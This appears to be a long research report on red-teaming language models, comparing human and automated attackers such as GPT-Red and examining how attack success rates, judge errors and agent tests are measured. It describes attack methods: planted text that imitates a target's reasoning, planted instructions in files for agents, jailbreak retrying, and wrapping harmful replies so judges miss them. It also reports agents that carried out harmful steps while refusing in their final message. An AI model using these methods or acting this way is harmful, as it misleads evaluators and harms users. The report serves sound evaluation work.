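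Access to the target also explains part of the gap. GPT-Red could test an attack on the target, see the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. Wallace and colleagues ran the same scenarios with GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack with no access to the target, and significantly better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did better still. It had also trained against a series of OpenAI's own models, whereas Gray Swan's contestants saw the models only under random false names.

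These differences make the size of the gap hard to interpret, but they don't remove the gap. On a fixed scenario with a clear test of success and plenty of queries, a trained attacker now does far better than the average human attack. In 2024 OpenAI described automated attackers as repetitive, and in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues considered people the stronger attackers, but neither description fits GPT-Red. It remains unknown whether GPT-Red would also beat a crowd of several hundred people competing for prizes.

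Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss. It has also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red-teaming alongside it. Other developers still pay for human attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan held its contest five more times between January and August 2026, and several developers are now sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as customers use them.

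Developers have another reason to keep people involved once they train a model on an automated attacker's results. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time, and none of the old human attacks succeeded, apart from one that the judge had marked wrongly. But GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red, and the contestants had written their attacks for older models, so neither result measures how well GPT-5.6 would resist new attacks by people.

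### How well the premises hold up

People and software may find different failures partly because they receive different instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people tend to concern a particular field and draw on the testers' expertise, while instructions for agents tend to target harm in general. People also usually work through a chat interface, while agents connect to a wider range of systems through programming interfaces. If a doctor finds dangerous medical advice and an agent finds leaked passwords, the difference may lie in what each was looking for, and an agent given the doctor's instructions might have found the same advice.

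When people and software attack the same scenarios, their findings can overlap a good deal. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack in which the planted text imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. OpenAI describes this type as novel, but Gray Swan's contestants were using it in late 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. The premise that people and software find different failures is therefore much more convincing when people choose which harms and situations to test than when both attack a fixed list.

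The premise that people and software can use each other's results has better support, at least for software using people's. Besides the replayed contest attacks, the evidence includes a test of GPT-Red on a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent sets prices and takes orders. People gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulated copy to practise on, and three goals, such as cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red worked out the attacks and achieved all three goals against the real machine. The researchers also found that it followed examples and general advice about strategy well, though they judged this by inspection and give no measurements. Evidence that people benefit from software's ideas is weaker. Some students in the shopping-assistant study said the suggested attacks gave them new ideas, but the study didn't show that this helped them find more failures.

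Researchers have studied the drawbacks of coordinating people and agents the least. The closest evidence comes from contests in which teams solve computer-security puzzles. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people often held back human-AI teams by writing poor prompts or lacking knowledge, whereas autonomous agents wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools. Red-teaming a model is different from breaking into software, but the same problem could easily arise there too. A person who knows less than the agent may slow it down, but a specialist who spots a harm that the agent would have ignored may be worth a long delay.

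Few studies give people and software the same tasks. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which tests a method of automated exploration, includes manual red-teaming among its baselines, but the figures for it represent typical outcomes from the security literature, not the results of an actual test. This report covers a comparison of people and software in African languages later, with the other multilingual results.

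### An experiment that would settle the matter

A fair test would need four groups of teams, each with the same budget. One group would use only people and another only software. A third would split its budget between people and software that worked separately and pooled their findings at the end. In the fourth, people and software would exchange results throughout.

Without the separate group, nobody could tell why combining people and software had worked. If that group beat both the human and the automated groups, people and software would be finding different enough failures to make using both worthwhile. If the group that exchanged results did better still, the exchange would be worth more than it cost. If it did worse, it would be best to run both kinds of test separately.

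The budget should be in money, and each group should pay for its own salaries, computing, preparation, coordination and checking of reports. Equal numbers of attempts would be unfair, since a person may spend several minutes on an attempt that software makes in seconds. If the budget left out checking, a program that produced thousands of false alarms would look cheaper than it was.

Organisers should assign testers to groups at random within each level of experience, so that the best attackers don't all end up in one group. Every group needs the same threat model, the same access and the same frozen version of the target. If software can test and revise its attacks, people must be able to as well. Part of the exercise should use a fixed list of goals, and part should let groups choose harms within a broad area, because people may be better than software at choosing them.

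The main result should be the number of distinct, confirmed failures. None of the studies above counts these. Crucible counts solved puzzles, Nasr and colleagues count broken scenarios, and Gray Swan's contest removed only exact duplicates, so two attacks that differed by one word could both count. In the experiment, reviewers who didn't know which group had produced a report would decide whether the failure was real, how serious it was, and whether it had the same cause as another. They would merge duplicates across all the groups, which would also directly measure how many failures both people and software found.

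Each group would need several teams, and each automated team would need its own independent run. With one team per group, a single gifted tester or lucky search could decide the result. The analysis should compare teams rather than attempts, because attempts by the same team aren't independent. The experiment would also need repeating with new attackers, since a result from the automated search of October 2025 might not have held for GPT-Red nine months later.

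## What an attack success rate measures

OpenAI reports attack success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human contestants, but the two figures probably count different things. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Published reports often omit the rule, and changing it can turn a low rate into a high one even when the target and the attack stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues examined when two such rates can be meaningfully compared, using measurement theory from the social sciences, which studies whether a number reflects what researchers take it to reflect.

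### The observed rate and the quantity it estimates

Suppose that 8 of the 200 replies in the bookshop's test gave away an ending, and that they involved 6 of the 40 novels. The shop could report that 4% of attempts succeeded, or that the attacker achieved 15% of the goals. Despite its name, an attack success rate is normally the share of goals achieved.

The 15% is a fact about 40 novels on one day. The shop wants to know something more general, namely how likely a customer with five tries is to get the ending of a novel in the catalogue. Its threat model defines that probability. The model consists, as before, of a success criterion *s*, a distribution of goals *D* and a set of conditions *C*. Draw a goal from *D*, attack it under *C*, and apply *s* to the replies:

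α = P(at least one reply satisfies s), for a goal drawn from D and attacked under C

Statisticians call α the estimand and the observed 15% the estimate.

Changing any part of the threat model produces a different α. If the shop counts only replies that name the culprit, the gardener's false alibi no longer counts. If it tests only famous novels, whose endings appeared many times in the model's training data, leaks will probably be more common than across the whole catalogue. The conditions include the number of attempts, what the attacker can see, and where the attacks came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares several models on 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan contest. It warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because contestants had attacked that model during the contest.

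Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify comparing two attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence: the two estimands must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity: each rate must measure its own estimand well. For that, the test goals must represent *D*, and the judge's verdicts must match *s* about equally well for both systems. Coherence comes first because more data can't fix a poor comparison. If a medical trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but they would still cover different periods.

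Comparing attack success rates across kinds of harm is often incoherent. If attacks on a target succeed for 60% of the fraud prompts and 20% of the weapons prompts, the fraud prompts may simply have been easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets were random samples of the prompts users send.

### From one attempt to many

Take a single goal, and let *p* be the probability that one attempt achieves it. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and *p* never changes, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

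1 − (1 − p)^K

For a set of goals, the one-shot rate allows each goal one attempt and one response, while the best-of-K rate counts a goal as achieved if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This is about 64% for p = 0.05 and K = 20, and about 98% for p = 0.01 and K = 392, although the attack is no better on the last attempt than on the first.

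*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes the opposite rule, that an attack counts only if *k* checks all find it harmful. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and one method's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The paper attributes the whole drop to randomness in the judge model's verdicts. The strict rule would have a far larger effect if it were applied to ten fresh replies. A goal with p = 0.5 would then pass about 0.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the best-of-10 rule. The best-of-K rate better describes an attacker who needs one harmful answer, and the strict rate better describes one who needs an attack to work every time.

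Studies use the names of these rules inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means best-of-K in one well-known study and the success rate of the single best prompt template across all goals in another.

The average *p* across many goals isn't enough to calculate their best-of-K rate. Suppose targets A and B both have a one-shot rate of 10% on 100 goals. For target A, every goal has p = 0.1. For target B, attempts always succeed on 10 goals and never on the other 90. With 20 attempts per goal, A's rate rises to about 88% and B's stays at 10%.

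Real results can lie between these extremes. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) had at least one success. If every attempt had carried the same independent 0.56% chance, the formula would give at least one success in about 67% of scenarios. The 45 or so successes were instead concentrated in 13 scenarios, which readers can see only because Anthropic published both figures.

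Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of *p* across goals with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where *a* is small if many goals have almost no chance of success. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. Their method assumes that attempts are independent.

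Differences in spread also explain why the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that an attack that makes random changes to a prompt did worse than another attack against GPT-4.1 mini with one attempt but better with 15, so a comparison of the two needs to state the number of attempts.

### 392 attempts against one

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established one, both on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings with which the model samples its reply. They took 8 replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge ruled on that one. The established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of characters to the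 request and improves the string over 500 steps. The researchers took a single reply to the final version.

Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the 0.89 as roughly a best-of-392 rate and the 0.31 as a one-shot rate. With 392 replies, a request would almost certainly count as a success even if each reply had only a 1% chance of succeeding. Because the two rates are measured differently, they don't show whether Generation Exploitation is the stronger or the weaker method. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 intermediate strings and counted a success if any of them worked.

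They also repeated the experiment with 49 replies from every setting. As temperature increased, the one-shot rate hardly changed, but the best-of-49 rate rose because more requests had at least a small chance of success, and repetition turned those chances into successes.

Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models with about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline was a single attempt with the unmodified request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 0.31, the best jailbreak reached 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model unmodified, 50 times each, the success rate was 0.83. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over plain requests could therefore have come from retrying.

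The 0.83 also needs some caution, because the model dates from 2023, the temperature was an unusually high 2.0, and the judge was not the one that Chu and colleagues had used. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on the same model, with 50 other requests and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one attempt per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of three judging methods. With 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 80% under the classifier that Huang and colleagues had released, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used, 50% under a stricter judge model, and about 42% under an informal reading by one of the researchers. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. Retrying clearly raises the success rate even on the stricter counts, but 0.83 is probably too high.

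Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing their budgets. On the model Vicuna, an attack based on a fictional scenario scored 32% with one reply per goal, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25. When each had at most five replies, the fictional scenario scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack had also gone from five separate starting points to one, so the number of replies can't account for the whole change. Five replies also took more computation for the rewriting attack, since rewriting needs extra calls to a model.

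Success rates measured with unequal attempt budgets can sometimes still support a conclusion. Anthropic points out that a single attempt succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%) than 15 attempts did against Opus 5 (2.0%). The success rate against Opus 5 can't be higher with one attempt than with 15, so Opus 5 did better on those attacks even though the unequal budgets put it at a disadvantage.

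### When people and software share the attempts

The formula for K attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same. A person who reads a refusal, changes approach and stops on success breaks both assumptions. The chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, and the number of attempts depends on the results.

The success rate of an adaptive attack can change as the attack proceeds. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes a search method that revises its attacks step by step. Against Claude Fable 5, 247 of its 477 successes came at the first step, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third. Because easy goals are achieved first, the success rate among the remaining goals can drop even if revision hasn't made the attacks worse.

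In a hypothetical exercise, software tries 100 goals once each and achieves 10. People then retry the other 90 as often as they like and achieve 45. A report that pools the two results gives an attack success rate of 55%.

The software's one-shot rate was 10%. People then tried only goals on which the software had failed and achieved 50% of them, but the report doesn't give the number of attempts they made. The total of 55% is arithmetically correct, but it is neither a one-shot rate nor a best-of-K rate for any known K. If people had stopped an hour earlier, the total might have been 40%.

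The 55% also doesn't show how much people added to what the software could have done alone. If each software attempt had a 10% chance of achieving its goal, seven more attempts per goal would have achieved, on average, about 47 of the remaining 90, slightly more than the 45 that people achieved. But if the software could only ever achieve the 10 goals it achieved on its first attempt, more attempts would have achieved none of those 45. The software's own contribution is just as unclear, because people never tried its 10 goals. Working alone with the same persistence, they might have achieved anywhere from 45 to 55 goals.

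Dividing successes by attempts doesn't solve the problem. If people made 1,700 attempts, the same exercise has a success rate of about 3% per attempt. Hard goals dominate that figure, because a goal achieved on the second try adds two attempts, while one that is never achieved may add dozens. Nasr and colleagues also warn that an average over human attackers can be misleadingly low, because many entries in open contests come from beginners or from people resubmitting the same text.

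The mix of attackers can affect which target looks safer. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared people, who had no limit on the length of their conversations, with six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests. People succeeded more often against all four defences. The automated attacks broke the defence Cygnet less often than the defence RR, but people broke Cygnet more often than RR. Either of the two could therefore look safer on a pooled rate, depending on the share of attacks made by people.

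Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, offer a better way to report attackers that adapt and stop on success. They let S be the number of the first strategy that works on a goal, and then use two functions from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times:

Discovery: Dis(s) = P(S ≤ s)

Hazard: h(s) = P(S = s | S ≥ s)

Discovery at strategy *s* is the probability that at least one of the first *s* strategies produces a jailbreak. Hazard is the probability that strategy *s* works, given that all the earlier ones failed. Talokar and colleagues allow an automated attacker up to ten strategies and sum the ten discovery values into a single score. If the first strategy succeeds on half the goals and the later ones succeed on none of the rest, the score is 5. If the first nine fail on every goal and the tenth succeeds on half, the score is 0.5.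 The final success rate is 50% in both cases.

The invented exercise could have used the same approach, with a limit of 30 human attempts per goal and a log of every attempt. Its results might then look like this:

| Attacker | Goals tried | Attempts allowed per goal | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All 100 | 1 | 10 (10%) |
| People | The 90 that software missed | Up to 3 | 20 (22%) |
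| People | The same 90 | Up to 10 | 35 (39%) |
| People | The same 90 | Up to 30 | 45 (50%) |
| Software, then people | All 100 | 1 by software, then up to 30 by people | 55 (55%) |

The 55% now describes a defined procedure, which the team could repeat on the next version of the target with equally skilled people. The team has to set the limit in advance because people left to themselves tend to abandon goals that look hopeless, and standard survival methods assume that giving up is unrelated to the chance of success.

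The table still lacks a row for the software alone making 30 more attempts at the same 90 goals. Without it, nobody can tell how much people added beyond repetition. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a baseline with the same number of replies as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stronger baseline from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which changes the prompt at random on each attempt. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting results both per attempt and cumulatively, and stating what the attacker does after an early success.

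### Test prompts that ask for nothing harmful

An attack success rate can be wrong because the test includes requests that don't belong in it. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Sent once and unmodified, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% of the time in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many asked for nothing forbidden. One in the adult-content category, for example, asked for tips on using dating apps.

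They then checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy from the time of the study. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer that it was able to help without producing anything forbidden. Llama 3 responded to the two harmless requests only by asking for more information. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had taken them as a sign that the models were breaking an explicit ban.

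Harmless prompts can also make a model that refuses too often look safe. Suppose 30 of 100 test prompts are harmless, and a model answers all 30 and 7 of the 70 harmful ones. Its reported attack success rate is 37%, although it complied with only 10% of the harmful requests. A model that refuses everything scores 0%, but 30 points of that 37-point difference come from refusing the harmless prompts.

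In mixed red-teaming, software that rephrases or translates a person's well-chosen seed prompt may soften it into an acceptable request. A person should therefore check a sample of the generated prompts as well as the replies, and judge whether full compliance with each prompt would satisfy the success criterion *s*. If it wouldn't, the prompt can't reveal a failure and shouldn't count towards the rate.

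### When red-teaming needs no rate

Many red-teamers would reply that they never set out to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, since a single confirmed example proves that a failure is possible. If the bookshop only wants to find and fix leaks, its staff can retry and change tactics freely. They still need a clear success criterion, because an example is useful only if the reply is a failure.

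The reply fails when somebody uses the results to claim that one version of a model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. It also fails when a team finds nothing and is reassured, since how much that result means depends on how hard the team looked. A team that may later want a rate should log every attempt, including the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A team that only wanted examples should publish them without a percentage, because readers will compare it with other percentages.

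## How people and models judge whether an attack succeeded

Every attack success rate depends on how individual replies are judged. The simplest judges search a reply for set phrases, such as those that usually open a refusal. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples, general chat models that apply a written rule, or people. All of them make mistakes, and the choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

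### False alarms and missed failures

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies it flags. In the bookshop's test, 8 of the 200 replies gave away an ending. If a judge flags 6 of those 8 and 12 of the 192 harmless replies, its TPR is 75% and its FPR is about 6%. It flags 18 replies in total, which gives a failure rate of 9% when the true rate is 4%.

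To put this in general terms, let *a* be the true success rate. Real failures make up a share *a* of the replies, and the judge flags a share TPR of them. Harmless replies make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge flags a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate that the judge will report on average:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. In the bookshop's test, two-thirds of the flagged replies were harmless, although the judge passed 94% of harmless replies. Best-of-K rates make this worse, because one false alarm is enough to count a goal as achieved. If its errors were independent, a judge with an FPR of 1% would report success on about 63% of goals after 100 attempts each against a target that never fails.

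The formula also shows when a published margin of error is too small. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on an automated attack that uses long conversations, estimates that its judge has an FPR of 12% and misses 15% of violations. It estimates that these mistakes change the measured success rate by about 2.5 percentage points either way. By the formula, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. A true rate of 5% would be measured as 16%, and one of 90% as 78%.

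Different types of judge tend to make different errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with the majority verdicts of human labellers on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the attacks that the human majority judged successful, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm. Three general chat models raised few false alarms, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks, so they would give very different success rates for the same replies.

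### Equal accuracy can still produce unequal rates

Using the same judge for two targets doesn't make their attack success rates comparable, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each target's replies are real failures and the judge is correct on 80% of the replies from each. Yet the expected success rates based on the judge's verdicts are 0.46 for target A and 0.60 for target B.

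These figures determine the judge's error rates. With *a* = 0.5, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. The expected rate is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B.

| Target | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

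B looks less safe because the judge catches more of its real failures and raises more false alarms about its harmless replies.

Real judges also make different errors depending on the target model and the attack. Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. Attacks that add meaningless characters to a request may produce garbled replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, the success rates from two newer judges differed by about 30% for two of the targets.

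### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives a correction:

a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For target A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for target B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. The team has to estimate a judge's TPR and FPR by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of replies.

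Each target needs its own labelled sample. If a team estimates a single TPR and FPR from A's and B's replies together, and gets 0.83 and 0.23, the corrected rates are 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The true rates are equal, but the correction has widened the apparent gap from 14 points to 23. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies any mismatch more when the judge is worse. Each language also needs its own sample, because a judge that works well on English replies may miss failures in Telugu. A team that compares two targets in five languages therefore needs ten labelled samples.

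*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data. The task was to judge two small models' answers to biology exam questions, but the arithmetic is the same for jailbreaks. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with a shared sample put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

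Using separate samples removed that confident error but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Another method starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. It got the direction of the gap right but estimated the gap at about three times its true size. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the judge's true and false positive rates are close, since no formula can make up for a poor judge.

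Some researchers instead multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the judge missed, so the result is the share of failures the judge catches times the true rate (TPR × a). If the judge catches 65% of failures, a true rate of 40% would come out as 26%.

### The joint exercise on AI agents

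Judging is harder when the target is an agent that takes actions as well as writing text. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. One strand tested cybersecurity with puzzles in which the agent had to find a hidden string. The other covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, where somebody has to read what the agent did and decide whether it was safe.

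In the fraud and leakage strand, two anonymous models served as agents and two others as judges. Each agent attempted 156 tasks once in each of nine languages. *International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, gives the total as about 1,500 tasks. The agents used simulated tools, so they could send money or email without affecting anyone. Some tasks came from a malicious user. In others the user was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, or the request was easy to carry out unsafely. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

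Human annotators judged that agent A passed 46% of tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. Agent B passed 23% on average, with a range of 14% to 35%. Some of the failures were successful attacks, but an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools. About 30% of innocent tasks in English ended in failures of execution. An attack success rate would have to exclude these refusals and execution failures.

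The two model judges disagreed with the annotators on about 23% and 28% of transcripts on average. Disagreement varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the better judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Both were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter than the annotators.

These averages hide large errors in opposite directions. In the Japanese team's analysis of the English tasks, one judge passed 26% of agent A's runs with planted instructions, whereas people passed 66%. On agent B's runs with innocent but risky requests, the same judge passed 72% and people passed 28%. These groups had only 38 and 25 tasks, but gaps of 40 and 44 points are too large to dismiss. In the Kenyan team's analysis of fraud transcripts in Kiswahili, one judge disagreed with people on 22% of agent A's transcripts and 53% of agent B's. A correction based on agent A's transcripts would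 therefore have been badly wrong for agent B.

A transcript contains the request, the agent's reasoning, every tool call and its result, and the final answer, parts of which can conflict. Some agents warned that a task was harmful and then did it. Others carried out the harmful step and refused in the final message, so a judge that relied mostly on that message would miss the failure. Agents also began malicious tasks and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, but some judges counted it as a pass. One judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

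It can also be unclear whether the request was harmful. The judge models classed a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as innocent, which was plainly wrong. But people also disagreed about some cases, such as sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Broken tools made results harder to interpret, because an agent that fails to send stolen data due to a software error hasn't shown that it would refuse. UK AISI concludes that judge models can give a rough indication but can't yet reliably replace people in assessing agents. The models predate 2026, so current judges may do better.

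### People disagree too

The exercise used human verdicts as its reference, but the annotators handled unclear transcripts inconsistently. Some chose pass or fail, while others marked them as impossible to assess. The national teams' appendices also report different results for what appear to be the same English runs. For agent B's 25 innocent but risky tasks, Australia's team reports a pass rate of 12% and Japan's reports 28%, a difference of four tasks. This may reflect different judgements or a reporting error.

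It is also unclear whether the judge models' verdicts influenced the annotators. Seah and colleagues write in one place that the verdicts were available as a reference, and in another that they kept them off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing people. If annotators did look at them, the true disagreement is probably higher than reported.

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

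κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 10% of replies as failures. They would agree on 82% of replies by chance, mainly because both pass 90% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In *ATTCK-R*, two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 300 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.73, which is conventionally considered substantial. They also graded violations as ordinary or severe, but the 0.73 measures only their agreement on whether a violation occurred. Two people with the same training can also make the same mistakes, and kappa doesn't measure that.

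Some disagreements are slips that a second reading would fix, but others arise because the labelling rule is incomplete. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts "partially successful" jailbreaks as successes, and a stricter study could reasonably count them as failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, told annotators to assess whether the target tried to comply, so a reply with instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. A specialist asked whether the reply was dangerous might label the same reply harmless.

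People who carefully apply the same rule for stereotyping or hate speech may still disagree, because they differ on what is harmful. A majority vote produces a label but doesn't resolve that disagreement, so a report should state whose standard it uses and how the votes split. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until somebody has defined the behaviour it should detect. Even a perfectly calculated correction only estimates the rate that these annotators would have reported if they had read everything.

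### When the judge guides the attack

Automated attackers often use a judge's scores to decide what to try next. The attack then gets better at raising the score, which it can do by eliciting harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. In *ATTCK-R*, the same judge guides the attacker and decides whether the attack succeeded, so one error can both misdirect the attack and count as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for this effect in 6,642 human-labelled replies from attacks on four open models. The harm people saw in the replies stayed roughly flat as the attacks went through more rounds of optimisation. On Gemma 3 1B, an attack that samples many replies had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

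The audit's best-known conclusion, that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip, applies to a difficult set of replies. The annotators saw only replies that one judge had already flagged, which excluded most ordinary refusals, and judges usually recognise those. The annotators considered 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The result is strong evidence against trusting a flag from a single judge, but it doesn't measure a judge's accuracy across a whole exercise.

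Errors can also hide successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* left harmful replies intact but surrounded them with innocent-sounding text, which reversed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. Adding a single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough to reverse a verdict. Judge models may also refuse to grade harmful material. If the software records that refusal as a pass for the target, the measured attack success rate falls even though the target's behavior hasn't changed.

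It helps to use a final judge whose scores the attacker never received. Ideally, this judge is also a different model from the target, because Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output. It may still share weaknesses with the judge that scored the attacker's earlier attempts, so people need to label a sample of the replies that the finished attack produced. Labels from an earlier round won't show weaknesses that the attacker has since learned to exploit.

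### Scoring severity separately

If judges record only whether an attack succeeded, a rude remark counts the same as a working cyberattack. Severity needs a separate score, because a target that often fails in minor ways may be less dangerous than one that fails rarely but causes serious harm.

In November 2026, Scale, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, published a method for cybersecurity in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Graders first score the request without seeing the reply, since a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code only has to choose a target, without first having to write the code from an explanation.

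The two scores together give a severity of critical, high or medium. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so if three partial answers together make up a tool, they are scored as if the model had provided the tool in one answer. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

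Scale reports a test of six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. A judge model found violations in 44% of replies from the worst model and under 1% of replies from the best two. When the judge flags under 1% of replies, few can be false alarms, but it could have missed many violations. If a judge caught only a tenth of the violations and raised no false alarms, it would report 1% when the true rate was 10%.

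Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreak techniques from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could discover it. A technique's score can change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

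### Dividing the judging between people and models

People can read every reply, a random sample, or only the replies on which two judge models disagree. To see how much these designs can differ, suppose an exercise produces 1,000 replies, of which 100 are real failures. Each judge model correctly flags 90% of the failures (its TPR) and wrongly flags 10% of the other replies (its FPR), and the people are always right.

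| Design | Replies that people read | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge model, no people | 0 | 18% |
| Full human review | 1,000 | 10% |
| Random audit | 200 | about 10%, give or take 4 points |
| Disagreements only, judges err independently | 180 | 10.8% |
| Disagreements only, judges make identical errors | 0 | 18% |

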